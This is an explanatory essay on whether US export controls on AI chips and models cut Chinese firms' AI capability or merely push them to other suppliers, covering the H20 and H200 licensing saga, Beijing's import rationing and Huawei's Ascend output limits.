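# Whether AI Chip and Model Export Controls Reduce Buyers' Capability or Only Their Choice of Suppliers

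## The two claims, the controls and how to test them

An export control is a law or order that requires a government licence to supply a good, a piece of software or a service to a foreign buyer. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips used to build and run artificial intelligence, mainly targeting China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

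AI models need a great deal of computing power, or "compute", both for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for this, and its main Chinese rival is Huawei. A Chinese firm that cannot buy from Nvidia might have to do less AI work, pay more for the same compute, or buy from Huawei and carry on as before. The debate over export controls is mostly about which of these happens.

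### What each side claims

Supporters say the controls deny China something it cannot get elsewhere. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes a Chinese AI industry "built on weaker domestic substitutes", whose firms need more chips, more electricity and bigger data centres to reach the performance that American firms get from Nvidia. David Feith, a former US official, argues in a text published by the Hudson Institute that this should matter more over time, because frontier AI developers with more compute can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and thinks they could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

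Opponents say the controls mostly make buyers switch suppliers. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by corporations, calls the policy "a cure worse than the disease." *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), by ITIF's president, Castro, argues that the controls pushed Chinese AI companies toward domestic chips. Five years earlier, those companies overwhelmingly used American technology and wrote their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. According to Castro, they switched because they could no longer count on the supply, and no company plans a billion-dollar business around a part that the next rule change may remove. Huawei grew on their orders, and Castro argues that every customer Nvidia loses now helps fund a competing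 industry.

A more modest claim between these two is that controls raise costs and delay progress. FDD also makes this claim, saying the controls were meant to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress and that the United States can use the delay to expand allied supply and deploy its own AI first. Castro grants that the controls have delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to accept worse technology, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success". The two are therefore closer than their titles suggest on whether the controls hurt China. They disagree over whether the delay outweighs the rival industry that may develop during it.

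### How a control works

A firm that wants to export a controlled chip applies to BIS for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy for that item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from a refusal and the applicant has to persuade them to approve the export, while under case-by-case review they start with no fixed answer. A presumption of denial also deters some firms from applying. When BIS moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it expected about 100 more applications a year because firms would be more likely to apply. A licence can also carry conditions, and the government can suspend or revoke it.

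Which chips need a licence depends mainly on a performance threshold. The yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP, which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give as:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, so the formula multiplies by 2. The length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on is b. A chip that does 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, the threshold BIS set in October 2022. If a chip handles several number lengths, its highest score counts.

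Sellers can design chips to fall just outside a threshold like this. The 2022 rule caught a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia promptly sold China the A800 and H800, near-copies of its controlled A100 and H100 with slower links. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying of any chip redesigned in this way, "I'm going to control it the very next day". BIS did not control the A800 and H800 until October 2023. The later criteria drop the link-speed test and also catch chips that score as little as 1,600 if they have enough performance per square millimetre, which makes it harder to avoid the controls by dividing the same silicon into smaller chips.

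Other controls depend on who the buyer is. BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5", wherever the chips are going. D:5 is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named foreign organisations, and exporters need a licence to supply these organisations with the items specified for them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that in November 2026 Washington put Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, on a trade blacklist with its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries, which essentially blocked shipments to all of them.

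The main American steps so far:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the means to make them |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the thresholds to catch redesigned chips and covers Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licence requirement that it never enforces |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips bound for China |
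| June 2026 | The government extends controls to AI models, with an order on those of the developer Anthropic |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms |

The January 2025 rule differs from the others in that, according to Pillsbury, another law firm, it would also have controlled the export of advanced models' weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but did not formally do so until the November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

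### Foreign availability

Congress addressed whether a refused buyer can simply go elsewhere in the 2018 statute behind these controls. Its policy section, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), states that when one country alone controls items "widely available from foreign sources", the control is generally "less effective in preventing end-users from acquiring those items". The statute also requires the Commerce Department to set up a process for assessing foreign availability, meaning whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in sufficient quantities to make the control, or the refusal of a licence, ineffective.

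BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out the working rules. The item must be available in fact, come from a non-US source, exist in sufficient quantity and be of comparable quality, which BIS judges by function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life. An exporter can file a claim with evidence such as a rival's catalogues or production figures, and the Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide. If the Secretary finds that the item meets the criteria, the Secretary lifts the control or grants the licence. The President can override that on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the foreign suppliers' governments to end the supply.

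The foreign availability test doesn't quite fit the argument because, for China and the other "controlled countries", sufficient quantity means enough to meet the country's military needs. By that definition, foreign availability would still exist if Huawei filled every order from the Chinese army but left every commercial AI lab short. The criteria also leave out price and delivery date.

The rules are also out of date. In June 2026 they still cited the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the 2018 statute repealed, and still listed Estonia and Ukraine as controlled countries alongside China. They apply only to controls with a national security basis, but BIS put its licence policy for AI chips in a section headed "Regional stability", so it is doubtful that an exporter of AI chips could use them. A cruder version of the idea remains in the BIS section on supercomputers, advanced chips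 and chipmaking equipment, which provides for case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign-made item "performs the same function", a phrase that sets no standard of quality or quantity.

### The test, with an invented example

A substitute is whatever the buyer can get in place of the refused product, and its quality, quantity, price and delivery date all matter. Testing any control therefore means asking what the government refused, what the buyer used instead, what the substitute cost, and what the buyer could or could not then do. The control has reduced capability if the buyer can do less than it could have without the control, whichever supplier it turns to. If the buyer does the same things with another seller's product, only its supplier has changed.

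In a hypothetical example, a firm has $100 million and plans to buy 10,000 chips at $10,000 each, but the US government blocks the sale. A domestic chip has half the performance and costs $8,000. If supply is unlimited, the firm can buy 12,500 domestic chips with the same budget, which gives it 62.5% of the compute it planned for. To get the full amount, it must buy 20,000 domestic chips for $160 million, and if each draws as much power as the original, it also pays for twice the electricity. A rich or government-backed firm can pay the extra 60% and get all the compute it planned for.

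Now suppose that the makers of the domestic chip can supply only 4,000 chips, a fifth of the former compute. The firm spends $32 million on them, has nothing to buy with the other $68 million, and loses 80% of its compute. A bigger budget wouldn't help. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, described a similar position in 2024, when he said that money had never been his company's problem and that the bans on chip shipments were.

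Suppose instead that the domestic chip equals the original in price, quality and supply. The firm buys 10,000 of them and does everything it had planned. Nvidia is $100 million poorer and that is the whole effect. (If the equal chip arrives two years late, the firm has lost those two years and nothing after them.)

Much of the public argument is about the quality of a single chip, which is only one input to this sum. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip on the American market, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. The ratio fell to 3.54 once Washington agreed in December 2025 to let the more powerful H200 go to approved buyers. Per dollar, the ratios were 5.16 for the H20 and 2.57 for the H200, so a fixed budget spent on H20s bought about 19% of the processing performance it would have bought in B300s,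 and about 39% if spent on H200s. These calculations assume that the controls hold and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip. The ratios measure the limits on Nvidia's exports, but Chinese buyers can also get computing power from Huawei's chips, old stock, smuggled hardware and remote access, which means renting chips that stay in a data centre in another country.

A buyer's loss must also be measured against what it would have had without the control, which nobody can observe. An AI Frontiers essay tries to reconstruct this for SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. In 2019 SMIC was due to receive its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is used to make the most advanced chips and is produced only by the Dutch company ASML. The United States pressed the Netherlands to stop the sale. If the sale had gone through, according to the essay, SMIC would probably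 have bought many more of these machines and could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. Measured against that, the controls set China back a great deal, even if SMIC's output has grown every year since. This is plausible, but it rests on guesses that Beijing would have paid, that SMIC would have mastered the machines, and that its Western competitors would have invested less.

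### Three meanings of capability

"Capability" can refer to the chips a buyer holds, the models it trains, or the models it can use. These three measures diverge more often than one might expect.

Chips are the easiest to count. Analysts convert a stock of different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. But buyers may not be using all the chips they hold. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025, many of them in badly run data centres belonging to state-owned firms.

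Most people who say the controls failed have trained models in mind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources but points out that DeepSeek still released a strong model for far less than its US competitors. In July 2025, AI Frontiers similarly concluded that the controls had badly hurt Chinese chipmaking but had "not really" held back the quality of Chinese models. This is good evidence that China could build a strong model under the controls. It is weaker evidence that the controls did not hold DeepSeek back, because we cannot compare its model with the one it would have trained with more chips. DeepSeek also did not turn to a Chinese supplier. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that it used a few thousand Nvidia H800s, and FDD traces its flagship models to older or rented Nvidia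 chips.

Capability also depends on which models a buyer can use. A lab can train an excellent model but lack the chips to serve it. After releasing its R1 model in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access for outside developers, presumably because it was short of inference compute, according to AI Frontiers. Conversely, a company that has never trained a model can use a strong one if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Export controls may greatly reduce the number of chips such a company has while barely affecting what it can do day to day.

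Much of the dispute comes from what each side measures. FDD looks at the number of chips and the time needed to deploy at scale, while Chatham House looks at the resulting model, so both can be right about the same firm in the same year.

### The short run and the long run

Because substitutes improve, a control that causes a real loss of capability in its first year may cause only a change of supplier in its tenth. Castro complains that the control itself speeds this up.

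FDD answers that China's drive for its own chips is older than the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and wrote self-sufficiency into its industrial plans from 2015, while the American controls took shape only after 2019. This is a fair point about the government's intentions, but it doesn't settle what companies would have bought. According to Castro, Chinese AI firms kept using Nvidia for years after those plans came out and changed course only when supply became uncertain. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, examine the reverse case, the decision to sell H200s to China again. They judge that the sales help Chinese labs train frontier models in the short term and do not appear to alter the push to replace American technology. Either side could cite this finding, because the push may never have depended on the controls, or the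 controls may have started it and it can no longer be stopped.

The controls also cover the production of substitute chips. The United States and its allies restrict the machines that make advanced chips and, more recently, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that every leading AI chip needs. AI Frontiers argues that Chinese firms still wanted Nvidia's chips in large numbers in 2025 because the restrictions on machines kept domestic chips from being available at the scale they needed. In the invented example, these controls hold supply down to a fifth. If they fail, the rest of the policy probably fails too.

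Historical evidence supports the sceptics over long periods. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the first industrial revolution but completely failed to keep it from rivals in Europe and the United States. They also see little evidence that the current performance gap will last long. However, a spinning machine was much easier to copy than a lithography tool that costs over $100 million and comes from a single company.

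The substitute can also improve without closing the gap. If supply of the domestic chip doubles every year, the firm that could get only a fifth of the compute it wanted will have as much as it first planned to buy after a little over two years. But if it would also have doubled its purchases from Nvidia every year, it still has only a fifth of what it could have had, and the shortfall is four times as large in the third year as in the first. Something like this may be happening. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity is 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and will be 2.2% in 2027.

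## Nvidia's H20 and H200 in China

After the October 2023 rules barred Nvidia from selling its better chips in China, it sold a weaker one there, the H20. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and in December agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200. Both times Washington allowed sales, Beijing held the chips back. Chinese firms therefore needed approval from both governments, and Beijing was the stricter of the two for much of 2026.

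### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall below the performance thresholds, so the US government had to restrict it another way. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips (Nvidia, 2026). Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write data, usually limits inference (running finished models), while raw processing performance usually limits training. A chip with a low TPP can therefore still be good at inference. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

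The government reversed its position within four months. It began reviewing licence applications in late July and granted some in August. President Trump had offered to allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to Fortune (2025), but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had published no regulation requiring this. Nvidia warned investors that paying such a share could bring lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay it. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 27 August, that it had shipped nothing under the new licences. Its H20 revenue from them was eventually about $60 million, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026), in a year when its total revenue was $215.9 billion.

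Nvidia blames the Chinese government for the missing sales. After members of the US Congress proposed mandatory security features in exported chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls. In September, China's antitrust regulator provisionally found that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them chips it had degraded to comply with American law.

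### The decision to sell the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, and that AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, could sell its equivalent, the MI325X, on the same terms (JD Supra, 2026). The H200, released in 2024, was the best chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H20. Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remained off limits.

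The H200 was old by then but far from obsolete. IFP calculates that it is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips. Buyers can also make up for slower chips by buying more of them. IFP estimates that a Chinese lab could use H200s to build a training cluster as capable as an American one for about 50% more money, and would pay no premium for many inference tasks. Nvidia advertises Blackwell as 30 times better than Hopper at inference, but IFP says this compares Blackwell's best case with Hopper's worst and ignores the price difference.

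Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters' sources cited in the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 a chip. A module of eight would cost roughly 1.5 million yuan, only a quarter more than a module of H20s had cost and about 15% less than the grey-market price.

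### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It offered case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must meet a long list of conditions to qualify. The H200 and the MI325X fall within those limits, but Blackwell remains under a presumption of denial.

Some of the export conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American use. IFP had raised this problem in December, since Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same high-bandwidth memory, silicon and packaging. For each product, the total processing performance shipped to China also may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United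 States since launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, for example, it could send China up to 500,000. American customers are moving on to newer chips, so the cap will hardly rise from year to year.

Other conditions concern the buyer. The chips may not go to military users, as BIS defines them, and the Chinese customer must screen anyone who rents computing power from it. The exporter must give BIS a list of the remote users in China, Russia and six other countries. If the customer runs a cloud service, the exporter must also verify that nobody will, without BIS's agreement, transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, that would seem to stop a Chinese cloud company from training an open-weight model on its licensed H200s and publishing it. BIS did not discuss that case in the rule.

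An independent, US-headquartered laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips are no better than the exporter said. The government uses this requirement to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and direct exports from there to China remain under a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing. The day before BIS's rule took effect, Trump ordered a 25% tariff on a narrow group of imported chips not meant for use in the United States, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains. H200s bound for China incur the tariff when they arrive for testing.

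Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers and does not expect to. Its company-wide gross margin was 75% in the quarter to July 2026, so it could probably afford to absorb the charge. In practice, the tariff is a tax on Nvidia rather than on Chinese buyers, and it does little to limit Chinese computing power.

### Beijing sets its own limit

Within days of Trump's announcement, Beijing began to consider its own conditions. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* cites reporting that two Chinese ministries called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they would need and for what. The ministries reportedly considered letting the companies import the chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. According to ServerNews, officials feared that access to advanced foreign chips would slow the domestic industry.

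Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February 2026 and told investors it did not know whether China would let any chips in. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by May about ten Chinese companies had American clearance to buy H200s but none had received any. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

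That month Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, according to reporting by The Information cited in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The total might be fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This division makes sense for Beijing because the H200 and Nvidia's software are hardest to replace in training, while inference gives domestic chipmakers a large market in the meantime.

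### Licences and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's licensing records. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 companies asked to send China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and a former US official, Chris McGuire, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. The January conditions refer to BIS's own definitions of a military user and do not mention the Pentagon's list, which may explain why the department approved sales to companies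 on it.

A licence only allows a sale, and the records listed large orders as approved but "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Nvidia's accounts are a better guide to deliveries. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, licensed H200s brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion, or under $890 million. In the next quarter, to 25 October, its licensed Hopper sales to China rose to $2.4 billion, about 2% of all revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $27,000 a chip, that is at most 33,000 chips in the first quarter and about 89,000 in the second, or roughly 120,000 in total. The estimate is rough because the price varied with order size and because the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, not only the H200, as Financial Express' *Has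 Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out.

| Measure | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Licence requests, December 2025 to May 2026 (Nvidia and AMD) | 3.4 million |
| US approvals in the same months (Nvidia and AMD) | 879,868 |
| Reported Chinese limit, July 2026 (H200) | under 200,000 |
| Estimated Nvidia deliveries to 25 October 2026 | about 120,000 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong, November 2026 (H200) | about 600,000 |

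The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, several times everything Nvidia has reported in licensed sales to China. Nvidia may not yet have sold most of them, or the two sources may have overestimated. Neither Reuters nor Nvidia has explained the discrepancy. The estimate of deliveries is consistent with the same story's report that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

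On 17 November Kress, by now interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts. She gave no reason. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the most vocal advocate of the sales, had resigned the week before over a personal scandal that also put the company's dealings with China under scrutiny. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Beijing's limit was below 200,000, Chinese buyers had already received more than half of the chips their government would allow, and the halt deprived them of at most about 80,000 more.

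### The argument for selling

Huang and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI when the policy changed, argued that American sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. This reverses Castro's argument. If shutting Nvidia out sent orders to Huawei, letting it back in should keep developers on CUDA, and Huawei would lose both those orders and the users who would find and fix the faults in its software. The United States would keep Blackwell and Rubin for itself and friendly countries, so China would depend on a supplier that always sold it older chips. Kessler defended the January rule similarly, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026).

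Nvidia says in its filings that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market by the middle of 2026, and that its absence helped competitors build larger developer and customer bases with which to challenge it worldwide. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but it also has a legal duty not to mislead investors, and the mechanism it describes is plausible.

The evidence for a collapse is more mixed than people on this side of the debate tend to admit. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024 and 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). These figures measure China's share of Nvidia's sales, not Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. In dollars, sales to China more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, despite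 the first two rounds of controls. The share fell because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew much faster. The sharp drop in sales to China came in 2025 and 2026, when first Washington and then Beijing stopped sales of data-centre chips almost completely.

### The reply that the chips only add to China's total

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) covers a House hearing held the day after BIS released the rule. The members of Congress and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that the H200 could speed up China's AI and military programmes. IFP's report makes the economic case for that warning, starting from Huawei's shortage of production capacity.

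Suppose Chinese firms want 100 units of compute and domestic factories can supply 20. If Nvidia sells them another 50, the domestic factories still sell all 20 of theirs, and Chinese firms have 70 units instead of 20. Nvidia would take business from Huawei only once it sold more than 80. Even then, Beijing could protect Huawei by requiring Chinese firms to buy some domestic chips, which IFP expected it to do regardless of what Washington decided. On this view, selling American chips to China does not slow its effort to build replacements.

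IFP also estimated how much AI computing power the United States and China would each get from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much as China, or 49 times as much if American firms made full use of Blackwell's ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips lack. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut the 21 to between 4.0 and 1.3, and the 49 to between 6.7 and 2.1, depending mostly on how much China bought. If the American total stayed the same, a fall from 21 to 4.0 would mean about five times as much new compute for China, and a fall to 1.3 about sixteen times as much. These multiples overstate the effect of H200 sales, because in IFP's scenarios China also smuggles in some Blackwells, and in some of them American buyers lose chips to Chinese buyers.

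The estimates depend on Beijing letting the chips in. IFP expected it to, because China had no competitor to the H200 and had not restricted it, but IFP was wrong. Around 120,000 chips were delivered, about 6% of the two million that Chinese firms were reported to have ordered. The estimates are therefore best read as what H200 sales could have added if both governments had wanted them, and the actual addition in 2026 was a small part of that.

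Beijing's refusal is awkward for both sides. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) links to a story whose headline says Sacks complained that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy. If the sales were meant to create dependence, a government that sees the plan can decline to take part, as Beijing did. But the refusal also suggests that Chinese officials believe the dependence argument. They had no reason to ration a chip their companies were desperate for unless they thought it would hurt the domestic industry. IFP's model, in which Huawei sells everything it makes anyway, does not explain the rationing well. Beijing is probably thinking several years ahead, to a time when Huawei can make enough chips and needs developers who already know how to use them. The dependence argument would then be about software habits and future orders,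 and today's sales figures could neither confirm nor refute it.

### Which government's limit counts

When two governments limit the same trade, the tighter limit determines how much buyers can get. Washington's limit was tighter for the H20 between April and July 2025, and for the H200 until the first licences in February 2026. Beijing's was tighter after those dates. The United States had approved about 880,000 chips by May, while Beijing was reportedly willing to admit fewer than 200,000. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million, about the same number would probably have reached the mainland. Beijing's limit therefore accounts for much of the compute that Chinese firms went without in 2026. The loss of Blackwell and Rubin chips is still due to Washington's limits, since nobody knows whether Beijing would admit them.

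Beijing blocked purchases that Chinese firms wanted to make, so supporters of the controls cannot count those lost sales as a success for American policy, and opponents cannot cite them as evidence that the firms no longer need Nvidia. Asking whether "China" lost capability or changed supplier is misleading because the firms and the state wanted different things. The firms lost capability in 2026, and the state accepted that loss in the hope of having a domestic supplier later.

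Washington's choices also influenced Beijing's. Chinese officials had watched the United States block the H20, then allow it for a fee, while Congress debated tracking devices for exported chips. A government that had never faced an export control might not have seen good, cheap chips as a danger. How much blame this shifts back to Washington depends on whether Beijing would have pushed just as hard for self-sufficiency without the controls, which remains unsettled.

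The prices suggest that the firms found no good substitute. One of CNA's sources said that by the end of October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. The worldwide rise in demand for AI chips may explain some of the increase, but buyers probably wouldn't pay that much if a domestic chip worked as well. Three people also said that small quantities of H200s had arrived through intermediaries.

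ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the American rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. That is nearly fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales to China in its best quarter. As with the H200, the orders may not all be delivered, and Beijing banned a similar card, the RTX 6000D, in 2025.

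## Huawei's Ascend chips as a replacement

Chinese firms that cannot get Nvidia's chips mostly turn to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI processors. Beijing rationed the H200 largely to keep orders going to Chinese chipmakers, of which Huawei is the biggest. Chinese companies already use Ascend chips in large numbers, mainly for inference. But Huawei can't yet make enough of them, or make them good enough, to replace the Nvidia chips that China would otherwise buy. This is mostly because of controls on factories, chipmaking machines and memory, which are separate from the ban on selling AI chips.

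### Manufacture at SMIC

Huawei designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) recounts how it lost access to the best of these, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 BIS extended its rules to chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, including TSMC's. Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC, which makes chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography.

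Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. SMIC prints its finest features with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, exposing the same layer several times to get detail that an extreme ultraviolet machine could print more directly. This is slower, costs more and makes errors more likely. In a report last updated in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chip fits about 224 million, and Epoch expects TSMC to keep its roughly two-to-one lead until 2030.

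Older machines also reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. A single flaw can ruin a die (one piece of silicon), so large dies fail more often than small ones. If flaws fall evenly across the wafer, the yield is approximately:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of flaws per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, which implies a D of about 0.0026. At the same rate, only 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies.

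Huawei has used both of those die sizes. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. In the example, the smaller die doubles the working silicon from each wafer. SMIC's real yields are not public, but *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of less than 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, against 90% at TSMC.

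Huawei's new flagship, the 950, is unusual in being slower than the old one, the 910C, because its die is smaller. The 950 scores about 8,000 on TPP, the measure BIS uses, and the 910C scores about 12,000. The 950's score is half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh of the B300's 54,000. McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910C's dies. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 on orders that did not come openly from Huawei. TSMC says it followed the rules, and it has since stopped supplying the Chinese firm that placed the orders. A teardown of the 910C also found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The Ascends that Chinese firms bought in 2025 were therefore partly foreign products, so the number sold is weak evidence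 of what China can make alone.

### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the production of HBM, the stacked memory in leading AI chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese firms anticipated the restriction and bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, by Epoch's estimate. A 910C needs eight such stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

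China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to fill the gap. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts CXMT three to four years behind the world leaders. CXMT also lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, so the equipment controls limit memory as well as logic chips. Huawei has therefore split the Ascend 950 into two versions. The 950PR handles the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's request. This stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth, so the chip can probably use cheaper memory that CXMT already makes in volume. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM for training and generating answers, where bandwidth matters more.

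Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available for each chip. The last column below is calculated from Epoch's total and the chips' peak speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
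| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

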